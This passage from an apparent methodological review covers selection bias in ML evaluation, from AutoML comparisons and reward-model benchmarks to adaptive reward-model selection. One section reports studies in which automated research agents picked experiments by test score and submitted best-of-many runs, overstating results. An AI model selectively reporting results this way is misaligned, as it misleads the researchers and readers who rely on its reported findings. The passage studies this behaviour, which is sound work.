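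The programs also used different amounts of computing time. Orcetra checked the time only before starting a new candidate, so it often ran past the limit. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

Zhang and Zhao ran a corrected comparison on a random sample of the datasets and obtained results on 143. This time, Orcetra chose its model on a separate validation split, an outside process enforced the deadline, and each program received the same number of processor cores.

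| Share of the 143 datasets won | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Corrected comparison | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

If 10% of the datasets were ties, three equally good programs would each win about 30%, so the corrected result is close to chance. Head to head, Orcetra beat FLAML 73 to 62 and AutoGluon 68 to 62, but neither difference was statistically significant.

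To isolate the effect of the selection rule, Zhang and Zhao scored each candidate on both the validation and the test data within the same search. Orcetra won on 37.5% of the 104 datasets when it selected on the test data and 32.7% when it selected on the validation data. Selecting on the test data therefore raised its win rate by 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining fall to unequal computing time.

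The attribution to computing time is less certain than the size of the total difference. In an earlier experiment with a 30-second limit, the programs ran one at a time, and Orcetra and FLAML used almost the same median time. Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. It also selected on the test data in that experiment, so selection may have mattered more there than in the corrected run. The corrected run also differed from the original in how many candidates Orcetra tried and how much data it trained them on, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to computing time.

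The selection raised Orcetra's accuracy by 0.27 points on average, about a fifth of the 1.30 points that the √(2 ln K) bound allows. It made no difference on two thirds of the classification datasets, because both rules chose models with the same test score, but it added 3.25 points on one dataset. Even a small average bias could change many wins, since Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original comparison was only 0.10 points. These figures apply to AutoML. The bias in a reward-model study could be smaller or larger, because such a study usually has far fewer candidates but each comes from a separate, noisy training run.

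### Win rates in papers that introduce new methods

Results tables rarely show how many versions the researchers tried, so it is hard to check many papers for the same problem. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) looked instead at how often new methods win in filter feature selection, which uses statistical measures to decide which columns of a dataset a model should learn from. They collected 28 studies published between 1994 and 2025 and calculated each study's win rate, the percentage of datasets on which the new method beat every baseline. If a study proposed several new methods, a win by any of them counted.

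The average win rate was 78.0%. It was lower in studies with more baselines or more datasets, and higher in studies with more new methods. A linear regression on these three numbers explained 33% of the variation between studies.

Chance alone would produce the same pattern for baselines and new methods, since J/(J+K) rises with J and falls with K. The table shows this fraction, calculated for each of the 25 studies that have a win rate and averaged by period.

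| Period | Studies | Average baselines | Average datasets | Average win rate | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2009 | 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 100% | 43% |
| 2010s | 11 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 75.7% | 36% |
| 2020s | 9 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 68.5% | 16% |

Between the 2010s and the 2020s, the win rate fell by 7 points while the rate expected by chance fell by 20, so the decline does not show that researchers have become more honest or that new methods have become less useful. Adding datasets does not change the expected win rate of a method with no advantage, but it makes a perfect record much harder to achieve by luck. It also leaves less room to report only the datasets where the method did well.

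All the averages are far above chance. The new methods may be better, the baselines may be weak, or the researchers may have chosen favourable datasets and settings. Ebiele and colleagues also recorded the most favourable configuration when a study reported several, which raises the win rate further. Six studies included an especially simple baseline that uses all the columns. In those studies, the new methods beat their rivals on 85% of datasets on average, but beat the full set of columns on only about 74%. The sample is small and was chosen by hand, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern.

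Comparing the same two methods across different papers can help separate real progress from favourable choices. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) did this for programs that clean up measurements of chemical marks on DNA. In papers that introduced a new method, it ranked above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). When researchers who had developed neither method later compared the same pairs, the newer one ranked higher in 64.3% of 77 comparisons.

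The later figure is still above 50%, so the newer methods were probably better on average. The drop of 30 points suggests that the original papers had exaggerated how reliably the newer methods outperformed the older ones. Buchka and colleagues mention several possible causes, including reporting only the best-performing variant, favourable datasets, and greater care in fixing problems with one's own method. Their survey cannot measure how much each contributed.

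*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast in work on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. In papers proposing new versions of SMOTE, the new version beat the original in 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that such gains shrank with stronger learning algorithms and an adjusted threshold for predicting the rare class.

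### AI systems that choose which result to report

The software systems Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 can carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it without human help. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether these systems use test scores to decide which experiments to write up.

The researchers gave the systems an invented task: classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. From each project's logs, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second set with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system chose one candidate from each set to take forward. A system that ignored the test scores would make the same choices in both.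 Each system made 200 choices per condition, ten for each of 20 projects.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

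Test scores influenced both systems' choices, but they influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more. It never chose the fifth candidate from the original set, but chose it almost half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose the first candidate most often. The ten repeats of a project are not independent, so the 200 choices provide less evidence than 200 independent choices would, but the change for The AI Scientist v2 is too large for this to matter much. The experiment does not measure how many points the selection adds to a reported score.

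Later work with newer agents has mixed results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that leading coding agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but selected them in up to 100% of their analyses in another. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Removing this selection eliminated most of the claimed improvement. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no such behaviour in two projects, where the agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

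Agents make it easy to increase J. A team that trains one version of its method and compares it with four reward models has a 20% chance of coming first by luck, while an agent that tries 96 equally good versions has a 96% chance. Readers need to know how many versions were tried, but the finished paper may not include that number. Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 projects, half of which had this kind of selection, and asked it to identify the affected ones. With only the papers, it was right 53.5% of the time and found 32% of the affected projects. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 70.0% of the time and found 67% of them.

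## How well a reward model can be chosen before any policy is trained

Testing a reward model on a benchmark takes far less compute than training a policy with it. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, the benchmark took about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each reinforcement-learning experiment used 16 GPUs for two days. But benchmark scores only roughly predict final performance, so researchers who use them to choose a reward model in advance may miss the best one. A team that has already trained a policy with every candidate is therefore tempted to choose by the final results instead.

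### What a benchmark measures and how researchers check it

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and staying on topic), the reward model must pick the one good answer among four, so random guessing would score 25%. The sixth domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer to these questions above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not been published before, so they are less likely to be in a reward model's training data.

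Accuracy of this kind depends mainly on the order of the scores. A reward model can rank answers correctly and still give them nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from. As Malik and colleagues note, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that the variance of the scores also affects reinforcement learning.

To check a benchmark, researchers score a pool of reward models on it, use each model to train a policy or to pick answers in best-of-n sampling, and calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the final results. Pearson's correlation r is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of raw values.

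In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with ten reward models, which they made by flipping different fractions of the preference labels in the training data. They treated each reward model in turn as the true human preferences and measured how well policies trained with the other nine did by that standard. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The 90 pairings used only ten reward models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.

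### Seventeen reward models on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies by proximal policy optimisation, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 points on nine tasks. Twelve of the reward models came from the same family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Of the five mismatched reward models, three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two had been trained only on a dataset with different prompts.

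| Group | Reward models | Benchmark score | Final score after reinforcement learning | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, strong | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Matched, weak | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 56.4 |

Among the nine strong matched reward models, benchmark scores spanned 18.7 points, but final policy scores spanned only 1.2. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly above the group's average of 60.1. The one with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy, which scored 60.7. The two scores have a correlation of −0.26 in this group, though with only nine models the true correlation could easily be zero or moderately positive.

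The nine final scores may differ almost entirely by chance, which would leave almost nothing to predict. Their standard deviation is 0.39, smaller than the difference between seeds in most of the training experiments described earlier. If the nine reward models were equally good and the noise had this standard deviation, the top score would be about 60.6 on average, almost exactly what Malik and colleagues observed. The published table lists two of the nine with the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two thirds as wide as the range of all nine scores.

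Each of these final scores also comes from the best checkpoint across runs with several training settings. Picking the best raises all the scores and probably narrows the random differences between them, because the maximum of several noisy results usually varies less than a single result. A team that trained once with each reward model could see a wider spread.

The benchmark can identify very weak reward models before any policy is trained. Of the three weak models in this experiment, the one that scored 41.4 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 56.4, about 4 points below the strong group. The one that scored 22.1, which is below chance, produced a policy that scored 54.2 and had learned almost nothing. The one that scored 6.1 produced a policy that scored 38.0, far below where it had started. These three were the controls with flipped preference labels, and few real pools would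 contain anything like them. Still, a reward model that scores near chance is a bad candidate, and a team can find this out in minutes. Final performance began to suffer somewhere between benchmark scores of 41.4 and 49.8, but twelve reward models are too few to place a threshold precisely, and it might be different for another policy.

Leaderboard rank is a worse guide in the mismatched group, where the five benchmark scores rank in exactly the reverse order of the final scores. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of all 17, 72.6, raised the policy's score from 54.1 to only 54.5, although it was also the best of the 17 in best-of-n sampling.

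| Pool | Final score with the benchmark's top choice | Average final score | Best final score in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 matched and strong | 59.8 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| All 12 matched | 59.8 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| All 17 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 60.7 |

In the full pool, a user who followed the benchmark would have done worse than one who picked at random. A sensible user would discard the mismatched reward models before following the benchmark, which gives 59.8, 0.9 below the best choice in hindsight. Researchers learned how much the match matters partly from these same 17 results, so 59.8 slightly overestimates what the rule would achieve elsewhere. The rule does fit the poor result in *RLAR* of the leaderboard's top reward model, which was built on Llama while the policy was a Qwen model.

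Switching to a different general benchmark would not have solved the problem. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other benchmark scores, including the original RewardBench. The same mismatched reward models did well on those too.

The link is much stronger for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on 16 candidate answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark and the average result on seven tasks. They measured this on answers from a fairly weak model, which they chose because it separates reward models well. With stronger models, more of the 16 answers were right, so the choice of reward model could make less difference.

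### What a rough predictor costs

Suppose a pool of K reward models has true final scores that are normally distributed with standard deviation d, and a benchmark whose scores have correlation ρ with them. The reward model that ranks first on the benchmark then has an expected true score of

$$\text{pool average}+\rho\,m_K\,d$$

where m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normals, as before. A perfect benchmark would gain m_K·d over a random choice, and a useless one would gain nothing.

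The same formula applies when the reward model is chosen in hindsight from one run per model. If the noise has standard deviation τ, the observed final score correlates with the true one at d/√(d²+τ²). The table compares the two rules for four reward models, a benchmark with ρ = 0.6, and noise of 0.8 points. All gains are relative to the pool average.

| True spread d | True gain from the benchmark's choice | True gain from the hindsight choice | Reported gain of the hindsight choice |
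|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.24 | 1.91 | 2.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

When the reward models differ a lot, choosing in hindsight works better, which explains its appeal. When they are nearly tied, choosing by the mediocre benchmark gives a slightly better reward model, but the hindsight choice has a much higher final score. A pool of strong, matched reward models, like the nine above, is probably closer to the second case. A team that carefully excludes poor candidates therefore ends up with a pool where the highest final score is mostly due to luck.

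Noise also makes a benchmark look less predictive than it is. On average, researchers would observe a correlation of ρ multiplied by d/√(d²+τ²), which is only about 0.27 for a benchmark with ρ = 0.6 when d is 0.4. So a low correlation within a group of similar reward models does not prove that the benchmark is bad.

### Benchmarks closer to the final task

Testing reward models on something closer to the policy's eventual task can improve the prediction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about the knowledge, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures. They used 17 reward models to train policies by GRPO, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and tested the policies on three multilingual cultural benchmarks.

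CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variance in final performance (r² above 0.6, or a correlation of at least 0.77). M-RewardBench, a translation of the general RewardBench, explained less than 10%, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The difference is plausible because CARB covers culture and M-RewardBench mostly doesn't. But GPT-4o helped write and translate CARB's prompts and also graded the policies on the open-ended tests, so part of the agreement could come from GPT-4o's biases.

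In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well a reward model benchmark predicts final performance when answers are tailored to individual users. They trained a half-billion-parameter policy using six reward models. The Spearman correlation between their benchmark and final performance was 0.37 for reinforcement learning and 0.26 for best-of-n sampling, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks.

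Even if benchmark scores had no relationship with final performance, six reward models would give a Spearman correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, measured on roughly 1,000 pairs of answers per domain. Those intervals show that the six accuracies are fairly precise, but not that their relationship with final performance would hold for a seventh reward model.

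The reward model with the highest average on the benchmark produced the best policy, but the one with the lowest average produced the second best. Two of the six policies ended with lower scores than the untrained model. Training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so these results may reflect unstable runs as much as the quality of the reward models.

### One reward model that changes the correlation

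Some reward models write an explanation before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on the final tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

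The researchers then read the explanations and found that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a reply because it used bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, this happened in 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. They proposed a fidelity score, which counts a correct choice only if another language model judges that the explanation contains the right reason, and trained new reward models to score well on it.

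Across what appear to be seven reward models, the fidelity score correlated far more strongly with final performance than ordinary accuracy did. Much of this difference comes from one model, RRM-32B. The table shows the published correlations alongside those recalculated from the published scores of the other six models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, published | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
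|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better in every row, but six reward models are too few to establish differences of this size. Leaving out RRM-32B isn't obviously right either, since a user would want to foresee a collapse. But Lai and colleagues devised the fidelity score to explain RRM-32B's collapse, and then included it in the evidence that the score predicts well. A fair test would need other reward models that fail in the same way.

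The 17 results from Malik and colleagues are just as sensitive. The overall correlation between benchmark score and final score is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model.

### How much a correlation over a few models can support

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, studied an earlier step, the choice of the language model from which to build a reward model. They built reward models from 40 language models and compared the results with 33 common benchmarks of the original models. To test whether a correlation r over n models differs from zero, they used

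$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

and most of the benchmarks passed. Several had correlations of 0.8 or more. These correlations predict the reward model's score on RewardBench, not the performance of any policy. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best alternative of similar size raised that score by 3% to 14%, but if the policy itself is a Llama model, the replacement could create the mismatch that hurt training in the experiments by Malik and colleagues.

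Even benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 did not reliably identify the top models. Ahrabian and colleagues measured how many of a benchmark's top five were also among the five best reward models, and kept only the benchmarks with at least two matches. Overlap at the top matters most to someone choosing one model, but it remained fairly low. A benchmark can have a high correlation over the whole range just by separating poor models from good ones.

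The next table shows how far a correlation can be trusted at the sample sizes in these studies. The third column gives the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.8. The last column covers the case where researchers try ten useless, unrelated predictors and report the one with the highest correlation. All the figures assume normally distributed scores and independent models.

| Models | Smallest correlation significant at 5% | Interval for an observed 0.8 | Typical best of ten useless predictors |
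|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 0.29 to 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 17 | 0.48 | 0.52 to 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 113 | 0.19 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.14 |

With six reward models, even a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with no relationship. The uncertainty is often greater than the table shows, because many reward models share a base model or training data and so are not independent.

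Picking the best predictor after seeing the final results creates the same kind of selection bias as picking the best reward model that way. The chosen predictor's correlation with those results is too high on average, and the excess is larger when researchers try more predictors or test them on fewer reward models. Real benchmarks tend to agree with one another, so trying ten of them inflates the correlation less than trying ten unrelated ones would. Chance alone can hardly explain a correlation of 0.8 over 40 reward models, but it could explain much of a moderate correlation over six or seven.

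Combining predictors makes it easier to fit noise. Ahrabian and colleagues combined four benchmarks with the number of parameters, and reported that this improved the overlap among the top five to ten models by 18% on average. They chose the combination's settings by cross-validation, but then fitted it to all 40 models and tested its ranking on those same models. The improvement is probably smaller for new models.

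Selection bias also affects the choice of a baseline. Suppose a team trains all its policies, finds that CARB ranks them better than RewardBench 2 does, and then calls CARB's top-ranked model the "best chosen in advance". No user had a reason to prefer CARB before seeing the results, so the choice depends on the final test results.

### Predicting a policy from policies that already exist

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tries to predict the policy that reinforcement learning would produce with a new reward, rather than predict a final score from a benchmark. The method imitates that policy by combining several others that were trained from the same reference model with different rewards.

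The method follows from the training goal given earlier, the average reward minus β times the drift from the reference model. In theory, the policy that maximises this goal satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_r(x)$$

where the last term depends only on the prompt. A trained policy's log-ratio to the reference model, on the left, is therefore a rescaled copy of its reward. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the ideal new policy has the same weighted sum of log-ratios:

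$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\sum_k\alpha_k\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

PoEM finds the weights α_k by scoring a small set of sample answers with the new reward model and linearly regressing those scores on the old policies' log-ratios. It then generates text one token at a time from the weighted combination, which approximates the formula for whole answers.

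Few new reward models are exact weighted sums of old ones. In an experiment with 20 simple rewards, such as readability or vocabulary diversity, Hamidieh and colleagues found that the policies' log-ratios varied in about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. A combination of old policies may therefore approximate a new policy even when no combination of old rewards matches the new reward. Before generating anything, users can check a coverage score, the share of variance in the new reward that the regression explains on sample answers it was not fitted to. If coverage is low, they should train a policy in the usual way.

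When the new reward combined old ones, PoEM recovered most of the gain in reward from actual training, often with errors comparable to the difference between two training runs. The experiments also covered learned reward models, including ten from different groups. One experiment attempted to predict the results of training with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B from five smaller models in its family. Most of the language experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

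A team with a dozen trained policies could use PoEM to screen further reward models without a training run for each. PoEM does not help with the first few reward models, because it needs policies already trained from the same starting model. It may also miss a collapse like the one with RRM-32B, because its formula describes an ideal policy. In a real run, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model that did not appear in the sample answers, and a high predicted reward would not reveal them.

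PoEM outputs a policy, so researchers still have to test how good it is. If they run the predicted policies on the final benchmarks and keep the reward model whose policy scores highest, they have again used test results to choose, even though they trained nothing new.

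## What a claim of adaptivity has to be compared with

Nobody can reliably identify the best reward model before training, so some researchers use adaptive methods, which choose from a pool of reward models during training and vary the choice by input or over time. To show that an adaptive method works, researchers usually compare its policy with policies trained on single reward models. But its policy can perform better for four reasons, not all of which require adaptivity.

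The method may simply have found a good reward model and stayed with it. It may have matched reward models to inputs, for example by using one for mathematics and another for chat. It may have switched reward models at the right time, because one that helps early in training can do harm later. Or it may have gained from mixing reward models, since a policy that learns from several has less opportunity to exploit the mistakes of any one.

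### Controls for each source of gain

Each control below except the first rules out some of these explanations. The last column lists the explanations that remain if the adaptive method beats that control by more than chance.

| Control | How to run it | Remaining explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Best chosen in advance | Train with the reward model that a stated rule picks before training | All four |
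| Best in hindsight | Train with every reward model and take the best policy | Matching, timing or mixing |
| Random choice | Pick a reward model at random for each input or batch | Favouring better reward models, matching or timing |
| Fixed mixture | Use each reward model as often as the adaptive method did, but in random order | Matching or timing |
| Shuffled inputs | Keep the method's choices from each stretch of training, but assign them to different inputs | Matching |

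The fixed mixture is a diagnostic. A user could not have run it instead of the adaptive method, because its shares are known only after that method has finished. Comparing against it matters because random choice is easy to beat. If two of four reward models are poor, a method can beat random choice by avoiding those two, even if it ignores the inputs.

Let A be the adaptive method's true score, S its score with shuffled inputs, F the score of the fixed mixture, R the score of random choice, and M the average score of the policies trained with single reward models. Then

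$$A-M=(A-S)+(S-F)+(F-R)+(R-M)$$

The four differences measure the gains from matching, from timing, from favouring better reward models, and from mixing. They add up exactly to the total gain, but each depends on the others to some extent. Timing, for example, may matter only when the inputs are also matched. Each score needs its own training runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A matching gain of half a point would therefore be hard to detect.

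*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) ran a control for the first explanation in small simulated worlds, using a language model to write reward functions as code. The adaptive method rewrote its reward function based on training results. The control wrote three reward functions at the start, tried each for 500 episodes, and trained with the best, using the same total number of episodes as the adaptive method.

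| Task | One reward function | Best of three | Repeated rewriting | Share of the gain that best of three achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 58.3% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 87% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 86.7% | 52% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 100% |

Picking a good fixed option accounts for most of the gain on two of the three tasks. Without the middle column, all of the gain would seem to come from rewriting. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats best of three as a strong baseline that requires no more resources than the method it is compared with.

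Matching can also fail outright. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) tested several selectors on predicting which students drop out of online courses. The selectors learned from past data which prediction model to use for each case, but they could not beat the best single model. A selector has to learn from limited data where each model is strong, and its mistakes can outweigh the gains from matching.

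Researchers also have to say whether the "best" baseline is the one that looked best in advance or the one that produced the best policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) presents a method that alternates between training a policy and improving the rubric, the written criteria by which a model grades it. One of its rivals, a conventional reward model, had the highest RewardBench 2 score but produced the weakest policy, 9.5 points behind the new method. Researchers choosing a baseline by RewardBench 2 score would therefore have reported a 9.5-point lead over the best baseline, although it was the worst in hindsight.

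### Regret against the best fixed option

Theorists have long used the best option in hindsight as a yardstick for algorithms that choose repeatedly. Suppose an algorithm picks option k_t for prompt t, and ℓ(t,k) is the loss that option k would incur on that prompt. After T prompts, the algorithm's regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(t,k_t)-\min_k\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(t,k)$$

*Which LLM to pick?* (2026) uses this definition for choosing among language models when correct answers are expensive to obtain. Its algorithm may request the correct answers to only a few prompts, but the best model in the formula is the one that would have the lowest loss if every answer were known. This use of hindsight is legitimate because nobody claims that a user could have known the best model in advance. Low regret means that the algorithm did almost as well as someone who knew the best model from the start. Negative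 regret means that it beat every fixed option, so it must have matched options to prompts or switched at the right time, even if only by luck.

Regret measured on a finite test contains the selection bias described earlier. Suppose four models are tested on 400 prompts, and each has a 70% chance of answering any prompt correctly, with independent errors. A selector that always uses the first model makes no mistake, because the other three are no better. But the highest-scoring model will answer about 9 more prompts correctly than the first on average, and this difference will be counted as the selector's regret. To avoid this, theorists often compare the selector with the option that has the lowest expected loss instead.

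When a policy is being trained, each choice of reward model changes the policy that the next choice will train. The formula can compare the reward models on the batches of one run, but it cannot show what policy would have resulted from using one of them from the start. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by keeping a separate policy for each reward function.

ORSO trains simulated robots. A robot's true objective, such as running fast, can be hard to learn from directly, so engineers add a shaping reward that gives more guidance during training. ORSO starts with K shaping rewards written by GPT-4 and an untrained policy for each. At each step, a selection algorithm picks one policy, trains it with its shaping reward for about a hundredth of a normal training run, and tests it on the true objective. The algorithm uses the results to pick the next policy, and at the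 end it returns the one that did best.

Researchers can legitimately use the true objective to make these choices because it is exactly what the user wants and the simulator can measure it at any time. Repeated testing still favours policies that scored well by luck, but the researchers can run the winning policy in new simulated episodes and report that score. A language-model study lacks this fresh measurement if it chooses among reward models by benchmark score and then reports the score on the same benchmark questions.

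Zhang and colleagues compared ORSO with a naive rule that gives every shaping reward equal training. With the largest training budget, ORSO's policies scored 56% higher on the true objective. Both rules used reward functions from the same kind of generator, so this is good evidence that ORSO spends training time more efficiently. The result isn't evidence for or against matching or mixing, because the policy that ORSO returns has learned from only one shaping reward. With a fixed pool, the most ORSO can do is find the best fixed option sooner.

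Because the best possible policy is unknown, Zhang and colleagues measured the regret in their published curves against a policy trained with a reward function that human experts had designed. The regret sometimes became negative, which means that ORSO had found a better reward function than the experts'. It doesn't mean that ORSO had beaten every fixed option in its pool.

They also prove a guarantee for one selection algorithm. If n is the number of turns that the best shaping reward has had, then with high probability the total regret accumulated by any shaping reward is at most

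$$6d\sqrt{n+1}+5c\sqrt{(n+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}}$$

Here d describes how quickly the best shaping reward's own policy improves, c is a constant, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The bound grows roughly with the square root of n, so poor shaping rewards take up a shrinking share of the training. But the proof assumes that one shaping reward has the highest cumulative performance at every stage, so it does not cover cases where a reward leads early and then falls behind.

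Language-model training can produce such a reversal. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained with two reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, one specially trained as a judge and the other off the shelf. The policy trained with the specialized judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. An adaptive method could gain by switching reward models before the decline, but a researcher could also gain by using one reward model and stopping early. A fair test of timing therefore has to let the fixed options stop early too.

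### LASeR and its single-model baselines

LASeR, by Nguyen and colleagues, treats the choice of reward model as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide his plays between trying several slot machines and using the one that has paid best. In LASeR, each reward model is a machine, and each batch of 16 training prompts is one play.

The policy generates 30 answers to each prompt. The chosen reward model scores them, and LASeR turns the scores into pairs of preferred and rejected answers for a DPO training step. On reasoning tasks, an extra term in the loss raises the probability of the preferred answers. The bandit receives the negative of the training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as its reward. A reward model therefore gets a higher reward when the policy easily learns to separate its preferred answers from its rejected ones. This signal uses no test results,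 but it does not measure whether the preferred answers are correct.

To choose the next reward model, LASeR averages the policy's numerical representations of the 16 prompts into one vector c. An algorithm called LinUCB picks the reward model k with the highest value of

$$c^\top\hat\theta_k+\alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c}$$

The first term predicts the bandit's reward from past batches. The second is larger for reward models that the algorithm has rarely tried on similar batches, so it encourages exploration, and α controls how much.

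The pool had four reward models with about 7 billion parameters each. The "Best RM" baseline is Zephyr-7B-Alpha, which was chosen in advance because it ranked highest of the four on the leaderboard. An appendix gives the scores for all four, so readers can also identify the best model in hindsight.

| Reward model used in training | Average | GSM8K | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 75.13 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 84.79 |
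| Zephyr-7B-Alpha, first on the leaderboard | 74.87 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 84.29 |
| Eurus-7B-KTO | 72.84 | 71.13 | 66.26 | 81.15 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 71.62 | 68.91 | 65.74 | 80.23 |
| Random choice for each batch | 74.74 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 84.37 |
| LASeR | 76.32 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 85.96 |
| LASeR with a frozen selector | 76.24 | 74.58 | 68.37 | 85.78 |
| LASeR with a bandit that ignores inputs | 76.39 | 75.04 | 68.56 | 85.58 |

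LASeR leads Zephyr, the reward model ranked first on the leaderboard, by 1.45 points and Qwen, the best in hindsight, by 1.19. It leads the worst reward model by 4.70. Choosing the baseline by leaderboard rank or in hindsight makes little difference here because Zephyr did nearly as well as Qwen.

The main results come from single runs, but Nguyen and colleagues repeated LASeR and the Zephyr baseline with five seeds. LASeR averaged 76.38 and Zephyr 74.82, a lead of 1.56 points, and the standard deviations on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. These scores varied much less than those of most training runs described earlier. On StrategyQA, which has 556 test questions, 0.09 points is half a question. If the scores of Qwen's policy vary as little across seeds, seed noise cannot explain LASeR's lead over it.

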